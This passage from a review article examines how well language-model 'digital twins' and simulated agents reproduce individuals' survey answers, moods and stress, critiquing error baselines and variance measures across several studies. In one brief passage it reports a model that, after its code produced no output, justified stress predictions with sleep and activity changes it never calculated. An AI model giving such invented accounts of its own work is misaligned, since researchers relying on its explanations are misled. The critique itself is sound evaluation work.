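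Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. They knew facts their originals did not and chose the textbook answer more often. Zhang and Ma found the same pattern in other models. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, the twins' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models with reported rates.

The exception was famous experiments, whose published results were probably in the model's training data. In a classic organ donation task, the twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option), but the participants did not. In a newer task on green energy, only the participants showed the effect.

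### The parts of an answer

A correlation near .2 could mean that people answer too erratically for anyone to predict, or that the twins miss something predictable. Ahn and colleagues separated these explanations by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

In an invented example, people rate from 0 to 100 how much crowds bother them, the average is 50, and Mara answers 75. She tends to answer questions 5 points higher than other people, which is her person signal. Crowds bother her in particular, which adds a person-by-item signal of 15 points. The last 5 points are noise. Four weeks later the noise might be −5, and she would answer 65. With two answers from each of about 2,000 people to the same questions, a statistical model can estimate how much each part contributes to the variance, but one person's answers are not enough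 to separate the parts.

Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, the researchers found that the stable parts made up 61.2% of the variance left after removing the item means, which is the ceiling described earlier. The person signal accounted for only 6.4 percentage points of this and the person-by-item signal for 54.8. People's answers therefore differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, and very little in a general tendency to answer high or low.

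The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' earlier answers to the same questions recovered 88% of the person signal and 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of what the twins missed was predictable in principle, at least with those earlier answers.

Ahn's team then scored language models' predictions in four datasets. The American National Election Studies (ANES) dataset contains predictions that Argyle's group made with GPT-3. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. Ahn's team generated predictions for 40 of them, using a model whose developers had trained it on the other 170.

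| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's 19 studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

The item mean beat the model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In Peng's studies, the model's average answers correlated at .774 with the human averages, so it predicted well what people in general would say. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates.

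The relatively high figure for ANES came almost entirely from party identification and ideology, which a model can largely infer from other political facts in a backstory. The model explained only 0.05% of the variance in patriotism. In Twin-2K-500, the person-by-item signal that the twins recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about the participants' own support for policies. It amounted to only 0.4% on 29 questions outside that policy task, although people differed from one another almost as consistently on those questions. A persona seems to help when it contains something closely related to the question, as the interviews in Park's study also suggest.

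### Richer personas, newer models and training

Ahn's team had data on three ways researchers could try to close the gap: giving the twin more information, using a better model, or training the model on human answers.

In Peng's studies, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero achieved a de-meaned R² of 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, 2.50% with a summary of the person's psychological profile, and 4.44% with the full record. Even the best result was far below a ceiling of about 60%.

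GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models scored between 2.19% and 3.44% with the full record. GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% at its default temperature, the fairer comparison, so using other models made no clear difference. All of these models are older than the Opus model in Park's rerun.

A simple statistical method, ridge regression, did better with the same records. This form of linear regression, which guards against overfitting, scored 9.00% in Peng's studies and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. It had an advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even so, its scores show that the records hold more usable information about individuals than the twins' answers reflect.

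Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, made the models' answers more varied, but not in the ways that people's answers vary. Peng's team trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce the participants' earlier answers. In the new studies, this reduced variance compression, raising the typical spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of variance, and the gap between its average answers and the human ones grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In Twin-2K-500, the recovered signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points after fine-tuning.

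Park and colleagues report the opposite. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, raised its GSS accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The results probably differ because Park's model, like the ridge regression, learned from other participants' answers to the questions it was later tested on, while Peng's was tested on questions that were new to it. Results on SocSci210 fit this explanation. One fine-tuned model reached a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the experiments used in its training and 0.73% on the others, where an untuned model scored 1.77%. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model how answers to a known question depend on the person, but this knowledge has not carried over to new questions.

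Park's results are also more favourable to twins in general. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the richest agents' answers correlated with the participants' at .64, while the participants' own answers correlated with their retest answers at .76. These figures estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes and tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, so the .64 is not directly comparable with Peng's .197. Still, the method alone does not easily explain such a large difference. The choice of questions probably matters most. A person's views on religion, politics and family are related to each other and come up in a life-story interview, unlike their willingness to share a particular headline.

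### Dates, personality and calibration

Psychological states change over time, so a twin should answer differently at different moments. Zhang and Ma tested part of this with COVID-Dynamic, a study that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. For each survey wave, they built twins from each participant's demographics and answers to that wave's standard questionnaires, then asked the twins to predict the participant's other answers from the same wave. They also varied what the prompt said about the time. Some prompts gave the correct date or described the state of the pandemic, some gave neither, and some referred to an invented pandemic with a past or future date.

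In the August 2020 wave, these changes made almost no difference. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.784 and 0.788, and that of two others varied by no more than half a percentage point. A fourth did somewhat worse with invented events and past dates. The models answered most questions about the date and events correctly, so they had processed the information, but it barely affected their predictions.

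The result suggests that adding "April 2020" to a prompt may not be enough to simulate the anxiety people felt that month. It doesn't show that twins cannot follow changes in people, because the persona already contained the person's answers from that wave, which may have made the date redundant, and accuracy is a poor measure for detecting small shifts. Zhang and Ma did not test whether a twin's answers rose and fell from wave to wave when its person's did.

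People's answers to questions about the same personality trait are only loosely related. Mara may worry a great deal yet rarely feel gloomy, although both count towards neuroticism. Zhang and Ma also measured how strongly each question is tied to the others in its trait, which they call its loading. In Twin-2K-500, more than half of the questions had significantly different loadings in twins and people. The twins' loadings were often too strong, so if Mara worries, her twin might report feeling gloomy as well. The differences recurred most often in neuroticism and openness. In COVID-Dynamic, which used another personality questionnaire, fewer than half of the questions differed, mostly in conscientiousness.

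A related test compared twins with humans on the correlations between the Big Five and other psychological scales, such as those for anxiety and affect. A useful twin of a neurotic person should have the neuroticism score that the person's anxiety would predict. The twins came closest to the human pattern of correlations when their personas contained the full record or just the parts most closely related to the Big Five. Personas with only demographics did worse. This is encouraging for research on groups, but the model may have inferred neuroticism from the person's other questionnaire answers. Simulating a state usually requires the reverse, which is estimating a person's current anxiety from a known level of neuroticism.

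Calibration improved these links further. Zhang and Ma used a random 10% to 50% of participants to learn how the twins' answers deviated from people's, then corrected the twins' answers for the rest. Correcting each question's average fixed the mean trait scores but did not help the twins tell people apart. A correction that also used the twin's own answer reduced errors in individual trait scores and brought each twin's profile closer to the real person's. The corrected scores also recovered more of the human correlations with other scales, most reliably when at least a quarter of the sample was used for calibration. Adding demographics to the correction made little difference. Researchers may thus get better correlations from twins, but they would still have to survey a good part of the sample.

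Results for free text were similarly mixed. When twins and people wrote about their memories of the pandemic, twins with full questionnaire data were closer than demographic twins to people in how much they discussed themes such as threat, nostalgia and social ties. But the twins mentioned fewer specific people and places than the humans did, and more information about the person did not close that gap.

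### How far this applies to states

Almost none of these studies asked twins to predict how someone felt at a particular moment.

| Data | What the twins had to predict | States? |
|---|---|---|
| Park's interviews | Opinions, background, some well-being; Big Five traits; choices in games | Hardly any |
| Peng's 19 studies | Attitudes, intentions, judgements, choices | In one study |
| Twin-2K-500 | Policy opinions and judgement tasks; Big Five traits | No |
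| ANES | Political attitudes | No |
| SocSci210 | Outcomes of many social science experiments | Not separated out |
| COVID-Dynamic | Social judgements, personality, written memories | Mostly as part of the persona |

Only one study in Peng's set measured states, and it had 1,000 participants. Some wrote for two minutes about a time they felt grateful, and a comparison group described their morning routine. Others wrote about an event they could not control, and their comparison group wrote about one they could. Everyone then rated how they felt on scales from 1 to 7, and the twins did the same writing and rating.

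| | Comparison group | After writing about the feeling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude, people | 5.19 | 6.00 | 0.81 |
| Gratitude, twins | 4.34 | 5.67 | 1.33 |
| Lack of control, people | 2.81 | 3.12 | 0.32 |
| Lack of control, twins | 2.79 | 3.79 | 1.00 |

The twins' ratings moved in the same direction as people's, but further. For gratitude, this may be partly because people who had only described their morning were already quite grateful, so their ratings had less room to rise. For lack of control, people and twins started level and the twins' ratings rose three times as much, so the starting point cannot explain the difference. The twins also differed from one another less than people did. After the gratitude exercise, the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.71, compared with 1.33 for people.

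This study also produced one of the better individual results. For the outcome labelled lack of control, the full persona raised the correlation between twins and people from .105 to .555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' answers ranked people fairly well, presumably because the personality questions in the persona bear on how much control people feel they have. Feelings closely related to questions in the persona may therefore be easier to predict than many of the opinions in the other studies.

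Mood questionnaires might also favour twins because a person's general tendency should explain more of the answers than it does in a mixture of policy questions and puzzles. Someone who is often nervous is usually also upset or irritable more often than others. The twins recovered a third of the part explained by this general tendency, rather than a tenth.

However, lasting characteristics can predict only the lasting part of a mood. When the students rated their negative affect "right now" on two occasions eight weeks apart, the ratings correlated at .45. By the reasoning behind the 61.2% ceiling, a twin given all of these students' lasting characteristics could explain at most about 45% of the differences in their negative affect at a given moment. Explaining the rest would require information about the day itself, such as the exam tomorrow and the five hours of sleep, which none of the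 Twin-2K-500 personas contained.

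## Simulated students compared with daily self-reports

In *LLM Agent-Based Simulation of Student Activities and Mental Health*, Sommuang, Kerdthaisong and colleagues (2025) built agents from the personality scores and daily smartphone records of 26 undergraduates at Dartmouth College in the United States, then compared the agents' stress and sleep with what the same students had reported. This tests fidelity to states more directly than the digital twin studies do. But they published average errors without a baseline, and a rough calculation suggests that guessing the same value every time would have done about as well.

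### The students and their phones

The human data come from *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014), which followed 48 students, 38 of them men, from one programming class through a ten-week term in spring 2013. The students' phones recorded location, movement and nearby conversation. They also showed them short questions about stress, mood, sleep and other matters, on average eight times a day, and the students answered roughly 70% of them. The team asked about stress more often around deadlines, so a plain average of a student's reports gives extra weight to stressful days.

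The stress question began "Right now, I am ...". According to *Towards Deep Learning Models for Psychological State Prediction using Smartphone Data* (2017), the options were "A little stressed", "Definitely stressed", "Stressed out", "Feeling good" and "Feeling great". The dataset contains about 2,300 answers, but some students gave very few, and the number per student ranges from 1 to 269.

Wang and colleagues found that students' stress was highest around midterms and finals, while their sleep was longest at the end of the first week and shortest during midterms and in the last week. A good simulation of these students should show the same pattern.

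### From phone records to a stress score

Each agent starts with a student's Big Five scores and class schedule, and with six numbers from 0 to 100 for stress, happiness, sleep, social life, stamina and knowledge. Every simulated week, the program gives the agent a log of the student's locations, converted from GPS coordinates into named places, and of what the phone's activity sensor recorded. The agent writes a journal entry about how the week felt, any challenges and its goals for the next week. A judge (a separate prompt to a language model) reads the entry and the current numbers, then returns new values for all six with reasons. The agent then answers a simulated EMA and, from week 2 to week 7, takes a ten-question test on Android programming.

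The behaviour in this simulation is therefore mostly real. If a student stayed in the library until two, the agent gets this from the log and only has to simulate how the student felt. The agent also has little memory, so a bad week affects the next one mainly through the six numbers. Sommuang and colleagues plan to add a memory system.

The researchers may not have scored the agents' own self-reports. They call the scored values the agents' "status", and none of their published prompts contains the EMA question. The errors may therefore come from the judge, which estimates a student's stress from a diary that another prompt produced.

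### The errors and their scales

The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report both the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight because it squares the errors before averaging them.

| | GPT-4o-mini, MAE | GPT-4o-mini, RMSE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MAE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
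| Stress | 0.675 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.873 |
| Sleep | 0.963 | 1.080 | 1.245 | 1.329 |
| Social level | 0.250 | 0.274 | 0.282 | 0.329 |

If students rated their stress from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini was off by about two thirds of a point. But the agents' stress runs from 0 to 100, and the researchers don't explain how they converted it. Dividing by 20 turns 50 into 2.5 and 10 into 0.5, while mapping 0 to 1 and 100 to 5 turns them into 3 and 1.4. The choice of conversion could easily matter more than the choice of model, since the two models' stress errors differ by only 0.075.

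According to Dartmouth College's *Dataset Details*, the files record each human answer as its position in the list of options. If the files list the stress options in the order given above, "Feeling great" is 5 and "Stressed out" is 3, so a researcher has to reorder these numbers before computing error. Sommuang's team does not mention this step.

The sleep error is even harder to interpret. StudentLife participants reported how many hours they had slept the night before, how well they had slept, and how much trouble they had staying awake the previous day. The files record an answer of 6.5 hours as the number 8. Depending on which answer the researchers used and how they coded it, an error of 0.963 could mean half an hour, an hour or one grade of sleep quality.

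If errors are normally distributed around zero, the MAE is about 80% of the RMSE. For Gemini's sleep values it is 94%, which suggests that the agents missed by a similar amount for nearly every student. The most likely reason is a shift common to all the agents, perhaps from the conversion between scales. If so, subtracting that shift would reduce the RMSE from 1.329 to about 0.47.

Social level has the smallest errors, which the researchers attribute to the stable influence of extraversion. However, they scored it against noise data rather than students' reports of how many people they had met, which StudentLife also collected, so the result doesn't show that agents can reproduce a self-report. The scale is also unknown. If it runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.25 is a quarter of the range.

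### What a constant guess would score

Published statistics on StudentLife allow a rough estimate of how well a method with no information about the student would do. The 2017 analysis averaged each student's answers by day, giving 1,078 values. Always guessing the median would be exactly right for 47% of them. If all the others were one step away, the MAE would be 0.53, and if a quarter of those were two steps away, it would be 0.66. GPT-4o-mini's MAE of 0.675 is slightly worse than even the higher estimate.

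This compares daily values with what Sommuang's team calls "cumulative" EMA, which may mean each student's average over the term. If so, a constant guess should be even more accurate, because averaging removes day-to-day variation. Guessing the class average for everyone would give an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the students' averages, so the agents would be more accurate only if that standard deviation exceeded 0.795.

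In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) predicted each student's own average for every day, using the 15 StudentLife students with enough data. The RMSE was 0.75, which measures how much the daily values varied around each student's average. If the students' averages also had a standard deviation of 0.795, the daily values would have a total standard deviation of about 1.09 (the square root of 0.75² + 0.795²). With 47% of days at the median, and assuming that the median is the middle option, about two fifths of the remaining days would have to be at the extremes of the scale. That is possible, but it is a large share for a distribution that the 2017 analysis describes as peaked.

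These estimates combine different selections of students, which matters in this dataset. *Learning Longitudinal Stress Dynamics from Irregular Self-Reports via Time Embeddings* (2025) notes that StudentLife has no standard split for training and testing models, and that data cleaning strongly affects model performance. Sommuang's team could resolve this by reporting the error of the class average for its own 26 students.

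A student's own average stress is a stricter baseline, and the right one for anyone who wants to know when a particular student is under strain. It is somewhat unfair to the agents because it requires earlier stress reports that they did not receive. DeMasi and colleagues trained conventional models on each student's location data, and the best had an RMSE of 0.78, slightly worse than the 0.75 from the average alone. This suggests that location data contains little information about daily stress, so the agents' errors may partly reflect weak data. DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed studies that predicted people's moods from sensors, and about 77% did not report this baseline.

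### Ups and downs over the term

An average error cannot show whether an agent's stress rose in the weeks when its student's did. Sommuang's team does not report correlations within students or compare the agents with a baseline that repeats each student's last self-report. The team also does not report a reassignment test, which here would mean giving each agent another student's phone records.

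The researchers suggest that stress and sleep were hard to predict because they depend on passing circumstances, such as upcoming exams, which a personality profile does not capture. StudentLife records how many deadlines each student had each day, with a peak in weeks 4 and 5, but the published journal prompt does not include them. Adding the deadlines would be an easy way to test this explanation.

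The researchers did examine how the agents' six numbers relate to one another. Happier agents had more social contact and more rest, while agents with more knowledge were often more stressed. The judge assigns all six numbers at once after reading one journal entry, so these correlations reflect associations in the language model. To learn whether students show the same patterns, the researchers would have to compute the same correlations from the students' reports.

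The models may also have learned during training that stress at Dartmouth rises at midterm, because StudentLife has been public since 2014 and many papers describe it. An agent could then reproduce the class's pattern without using the phone records. Those papers would help less with simulating individual students, and the size of the errors does not suggest that the models had memorised individual answers.

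All the results come from one small class at one college, and Sommuang and colleagues call them preliminary. But on the project's website, they propose using the agents to test interventions, study peer influence and conduct interviews about simulated mental health. To show whether more sleep reduces stress, an agent must get the size of that effect right, and these errors do not measure whether it does.

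### Filling in missing self-reports

Participants in phone studies leave many questions unanswered, and a simulation could in principle supply the missing answers. In *SeSaMe*, Choube, Das Swain and Mishra (2024) tested a first step towards this by giving GPT-4 a person's answers to one questionnaire and asking it to fill in another as that person would. They used 80 sets of answers from 40 StudentLife participants, collected before and after the term, and the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers of 369 people recruited online. The table shows some of the correlations they found.

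| Given → simulated | Given scale with real answers | Given scale with simulated answers | Simulated with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression → anxiety | .85 | .94 | .79 |
| Anxiety → depression | .85 | .95 | .80 |
| Depression → stress | .53 | .91 | .52 |
| Stress → loneliness | .32 | .82 | .32 |
| Depression → loneliness | .33 | .67 | .42 |
| Flourishing → loneliness | −.56 | −.25 | .14 |

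For 13 of the 14 pairs of scales, GPT-4 made the two scales much more closely related than they are in people. Real students with the same stress score differ a good deal in loneliness, but their simulated versions hardly do. This is a serious flaw if the simulated answers are used to study how stress and loneliness are related.

The first and last columns show whether GPT-4's simulated scores track people's real scores better than the original scale does. Depression scores correlate with real anxiety at .85, but the anxiety scores GPT-4 simulated from them correlate with it at only .79, so the simulation loses information. Ignoring the sign, the simulated scores have the stronger correlation in only four of the 14 pairs, and by at most .09, which suggests that GPT-4 added little about the person beyond the original total.

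Simulated scores can still be useful. Choube and colleagues used them to train models to detect anxiety and depression from call and text logs, then tested the models on real scores. The anxiety models did better than those trained on real scores, perhaps because the simulated scores were less noisy. The depression models did about as well at low cut-offs but worse at higher ones, where people's anxiety varied more.

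Choube's team advises against replacing human data entirely, but suggests that researchers could simulate some of the daily surveys in a long study and collect real answers now and then as a check. That check only covers the days when people respond. The team also notes that people with mental health problems are less likely to answer such questionnaires, so a model might do well on the days they answered and fail on the bad days they skipped.

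### Inferring a state and simulating a person

A model can estimate someone's stress without simulating them. Suppose Mara's phone shows that she was in the library until 2 a.m. and slept for five hours. A model that estimates her state would infer from this record that she was probably stressed. A model that simulates her is given only the fact that she has an exam tomorrow. It has to generate both the late night and the stress, then use both to simulate the next day. Sommuang's agents fall between the two, because they write in the first person but receive the student's actual behaviour.

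Outputs should also vary by different amounts in the two tasks. A model that infers states should stay near the average when the evidence is weak to keep its errors small, so its estimates should vary less than people's reports. A simulation should vary as much as people do, even though this increases its average error.

In early work on inference, *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features*, Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro descriptions of ten Australian students' weekly phone use. The model predicted how strongly each student had felt ten emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average error was 1.65 without examples and about 0.75 when it was also given ten of the student's other weeks with their ratings. Much of the improvement for negative emotions came from the first example. The model may have learned how the student's phone use relates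 to their mood, or it may have repeated their usual ratings. The study did not include a comparison with the average ratings from the example weeks, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *BALMS*, include a similar baseline, which always guesses the average answer in a separate set of training data. They tested five language models in four systems that handle sensor data differently, for example by putting it all in the prompt, retrieving similar past days or writing code to analyse it. They ran each combination with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 results per dataset.

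| Self-report to predict | Error of the average | Lowest model error | Results better than the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily mood, university students in Mongolia | 0.58 | 0.41 | 9 of 40 |
| Daily stress, 16 people wearing Fitbits | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3 of 40 |
| Weekly anxiety, college students | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 of 40 |

The models had no examples of the answers, which gave the average an advantage, but the stress prompt helped them by including the person's self-reported mood. None of the five models was among the strongest available in 2026. The more capable ones, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had the best mood results, so newer models may well do better.

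Even an error below the baseline doesn't prove that a model used the sensor data. The models answer in whole numbers, but the average is usually a fraction. If seven of ten answers are 3 and the rest are 4, guessing the average of 3.3 gives a mean error of 0.42, while always answering 3 gives 0.30. In one combination that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the model rated stress as 3 on 77% of days. Its error was a fairly low 0.57 because 3 was close to the true average. It rated anxiety as 2 in 86% of cases, but 2 was far from the average, and its error was 1.52.

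The explanations were no more reliable. This combination used the system that writes code, and the code often produced no output. In 8 of the 10 stress predictions that the researchers traced, the model ran out of steps and then justified its answer with plausible changes in sleep or activity that it had never calculated.

Better inference from sensors would help psychologists monitor people, but testing an intervention on simulated people also requires simulating how they react to it. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) explores whether language models can generate the interactions needed to compare versions of an app that learns which support to offer users in different states, before real people use it. If the app sends Mara a new kind of message the night before her exam, there is no record of how she reacted to such a message before, so the simulation has to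 supply her reaction.

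## Day-to-day change in psychological states

Vaid and Whillans compare simulated employees with published norms for how states vary from day to day, rather than following real people as Sommuang's team does. This comparison can show whether a group of agents changes too little, too much or for the wrong reasons, but not whether an agent matches a particular person.

### How people's states vary

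Researchers express the split between stable differences and daily changes as a single number, the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people's averages:

ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

The stable share of the variation depends on the state. In the norms that Vaid and Whillans use, it is about 0.75 for states such as engagement at work, but only 0.34 for daily exhaustion and 0.40 for fatigue. A colleague's usual level is therefore a much better guide to their engagement today than to their exhaustion. Mood seems closer to exhaustion, since a little under half of the variation in the PANAS students' momentary negative affect was stable.

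States also carry over from one day to the next. If Mara's stress is 20 points above her usual level tonight, some of that will probably remain tomorrow. The simplest model of this is:

expected deviation tomorrow = φ × deviation today

If φ is 0.3, Mara can expect to be 6 points above her usual level tomorrow and about 2 points above it the day after. Psychologists call this persistence emotional inertia. *InertiaMPDD* (2026), a paper on detecting depression from recordings, notes that researchers have linked it to depression. If a simulation carries nothing over from one day to the next, φ will be close to zero, even if each day's stress seems realistic.

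People higher in neuroticism tend to have larger mood swings. *Neuroticism developmental courses* describes a study in which Miller, Vachon and Lynam contacted undergraduates eight times a day for a week. The more neurotic students had more negative affect on average, and it fluctuated more. The review *Individual differences in emotional reactivity* also links neuroticism to stronger reactions to stressors. Asking people in the moment is especially useful here, because neurotic people may have a bias towards negative information that distorts what they recall, as *The Effect of Personality on Daily Life Emotional Processes* points out.

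*Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* reports that more neurotic people's feelings vary more when their momentary well-being is high, but less when it is low. This fits with other findings that their unpleasant moods last longer. Larger swings are therefore too simple a target for a simulation, because an agent that became anxious and recovered at random would have them without getting stuck in a bad mood.

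### Three hundred synthetic employees

Vaid and Whillans began with 300 invented employees. For each one, a program drew five trait scores from a joint distribution based on published means, standard deviations and correlations for the Big Five. It then calculated the employee's usual level of four states:

- work engagement, the vigour and absorption a person brings to work (rated 1–7)
- psychological safety, a shared confidence that the team tolerates interpersonal risk (1–4)
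- creativity, the generation of new and useful ideas (1–6)
- team trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to the team's actions (1–5)

Each usual level, or baseline, is a weighted sum of the employee's traits, with weights (β) that the researchers took from meta-analyses:

baseline = β₁ × openness + β₂ × conscientiousness + β₃ × extraversion + β₄ × agreeableness + β₅ × neuroticism

They also used published ICCs to divide each state's total standard deviation σ into a part between people, σ√ICC, and a part within people, σ√(1 − ICC). With an ICC of 0.75, these are 0.87σ and 0.50σ, so employees' averages should differ from one another by more than each employee's state changes from day to day.

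Next, the program sampled indicators of each employee's circumstances on six workdays. A language model turned these indicators into a short narrative of each day and also wrote a portrait of each employee. It wrote these texts only once, so all the tested models received the same ones.

Finally, 36 models played the employees. Each received a prompt in which it had just lived this day and the time was 5:30 p.m., with instructions to report how it actually felt. The prompt also included the portrait, a description of how the employee tends to react, the day's narrative, and the employee's baseline and typical range for each state. Thirty-four models completed the task, each rating 1,800 days on four scales.

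### What the models reproduced

The benchmark has six criteria for whether the ratings behave like repeated human measurements, and separate tests of whether the states relate to traits and daily events as expected.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direction of relations between traits and average states | Correct in 84.3% of cases (75% to 100%, depending on the model) |
| Direction of relations between daily events and states | Correct in 72.6% of cases |
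| Strength of those daily relations | Correlations near 0.05; 0.20 to 0.70 in people |
| Split between stable differences and daily change | 26 of 34 models pass |
| Use of the whole scale, without too many extreme answers | 34 of 34 pass |
| Distributions; correlations among the states; the patterns underlying those correlations | Few pass |
| Most criteria met by any model | 3 of 6 |

Some criteria are more informative than others. When judging daily change, the researchers accept a within-person standard deviation that is off by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, so passing does not require a close match. They also describe their targets for the correlations among states as placeholders from the literature, so a failure to meet those targets may be partly due to the targets themselves.

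Larger models did no better overall. Gemma-2-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, came closest to human daily variation, with within-person standard deviations typically about 4% from the human norm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was second, at about 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model was off by about 16% and the 70-billion-parameter model by about 42%. Gemma-3-4B was the least accurate on this measure, off by a factor of about 1.5, but it was the only model to get the direction of every trait–state relation right.

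### Relations the design supplied

The 84.3% is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculated each employee's baseline from their traits, using coefficients from the literature, and put it in the prompt. A model that repeated this baseline every day, regardless of the narrative, would reproduce nearly all the published directions. It might miss a few weak ones, which can reverse by chance in a sample of 300.

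The models' scores move in steps of five percentage points, which fits 20 relations (five traits times four states), so a typical model got about 17 right. Judging whether the models added anything would require the score of a program that only copies the baselines. Such a program could well get more than 17 right, which would mean the models made the relations slightly worse.

The same problem affects the split between stable differences and daily change. The prompt gives the employee's typical range, so a model can roughly match the size of daily changes by staying within it. The benchmark also checks whether more neurotic employees have lower engagement and larger swings, but the prompt already gives their baselines and describes how they react.

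A comparison across countries has a similar limitation. Vaid and Whillans created new simulated employees for six countries by shifting their traits in line with Hofstede's work on cultural differences. The simulated differences between countries then matched the directions based on Hofstede in up to 75% of cases. The correlations among the four states stayed almost the same from country to country. The researchers treat this as a strength, but it could also mean that the models apply one general pattern everywhere.

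To separate the models' own knowledge from the information in the prompt, researchers could remove the baselines and give only the portrait and the day's narrative. Vaid and Whillans removed the baseline when they studied daily events. With one model, the share of daily relations with the correct direction rose from 71% to 77%, so including the baseline had slightly hindered the model's reactions to events.

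### Why the daily signal is so weak

The relations between daily events and states are a better test, because the researchers did not put them into the data. If heavy workloads go with low engagement, for example, that link must come from the diary or the model rating it. But the correlations are close to what chance would produce. Vaid and Whillans estimated the sampling noise for 1,800 days at about 0.023. When they had three sizes of GPT-4.1 rate the diaries again, the average absolute correlation was between 0.023 and 0.028.

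With that amount of noise, even if the true correlation were only 0.015, its estimate would have the correct sign nearly three quarters of the time. A correlation about that weak is therefore enough to get 72.6% of the directions right.

Vaid and Whillans attribute the weak correlations to what they call the safe-deviation tendency, in which the model correctly predicts the direction of a day's change in a state but underestimates its size. On this account, the model gives something like the average of all plausible reactions, and its training favours moderate answers.

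Ratings that move too little in response to events cannot by themselves produce weak correlations. If Mara's simulated stress always followed her workload but moved only half as far as it should, the correlation would still be perfect, because correlations do not depend on the size of the movements. Such ratings would instead vary too little from day to day, and most models had roughly the right amount of daily variation. However, the changes in the employees' states had very little to do with the events that the program had sampled.

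The changes were not random either. Two ratings of the same diaries agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97. Even if the remaining 3% of variance were all noise in the daily changes, it would reduce a correlation by only about 6%. The models apparently responded consistently to something in the diaries that was only loosely connected to the sampled events.

This suggests that much of the signal was lost when the first model turned events into diaries. If half a sentence of a diary is about a crushing workload and the rest is about a pleasant lunch, even a perfect reader will rate the day too highly. This loss would also explain why the correlations were weak for models of every size, and why changing the temperature or the rating prompt did not help. Vaid and Whillans acknowledge that the signal weakens both when events become a diary and when the diary becomes a rating, and suggest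 more vivid diaries. But their conclusion that the models lack the capacity to change a state strongly enough does not follow from a test in which all the models read the same diaries.

To locate the problem, researchers could give the models the list of events without a diary, have a different model write the diaries, or ask people to read the diaries and rate the four states. If people's ratings correlated with the events at only 0.05, the problem would be in the diaries.

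Another explanation, from Vaid and Whillans, is that engagement and the other three states are so stable that they leave little variation for events to explain. But the published human correlations of 0.20 to 0.70 also come from people whose states are mostly stable. Low variation limits a correlation only if much of that variation is noise or rounding.

They tested the idea on three states that change more from day to day:

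| State | ICC | Average within-person correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| The four original states | About 0.75 | 0.023 |
| Flow (complete absorption in a task) | 0.48 | 0.069 |
| Fatigue | 0.40 | 0.075 |
| Exhaustion | 0.34 | 0.058 |

The correlations are about three times as high for these states, which is mildly encouraging for simulations of stress. But they are far below 0.20, and exhaustion, which varies most from day to day, has the lowest correlation of the three. Each figure is also based on only eight relations.

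### Carry-over and real individuals

The benchmark covers only six days, which is too few to show much about whether a bad day affects the next one. To measure carry-over, researchers subtract each person's average and check whether a high day tends to follow another high day. The six deviations must add up to zero, so when one is high, the others are lower on average. This makes the expected correlation between one day and the next −0.2 when there is no carry-over, and a true carry-over of 0.2 would appear slightly negative. Over 60 days, the bias would be only about −0.02. Vaid and Whillans therefore treat their carry-over results only as a rough indication of direction.

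A longer simulation would not be enough on its own. The rating prompt contains today's diary but not yesterday's ratings, so any carry-over in how the employee feels has to come through the diary. Even with 60 days, the test would mainly measure how the diary-writing model connects one day to the next.

Stable answers are much easier to achieve than realistic day-to-day change. In *Stable Personas* (2026), agents' descriptions of themselves changed little during a conversation, even as observers saw less of the persona in their behaviour. This consistency is desirable when simulating traits but a defect when simulating moods, which should change over time.

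Because the employees are invented, the benchmark also cannot show whether an agent would have a bad day when a particular person does. Vaid and Whillans call this a separate and harder problem that requires repeated data from real people. They report that giving a model a person's measured history, such as earlier answers, raises the overall correlations but leaves the within-person part near chance. The model can apparently use the history to estimate how the person usually feels, which a simple average would also do, but not to predict when that will change.

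Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic or Authentic?*, tried to give simulated patients a more realistic past. They criticise personas that describe a patient at a single moment, because the model then invents the rest of the history. Their program, Deprofile, extracts life events and symptoms from dated social media posts by people with depression. It groups these into periods (for example, seven days) and turns each period into a memory card with a label such as "3 days ago". When the agent talks about the past, it must refer to these dates and may not invent details.

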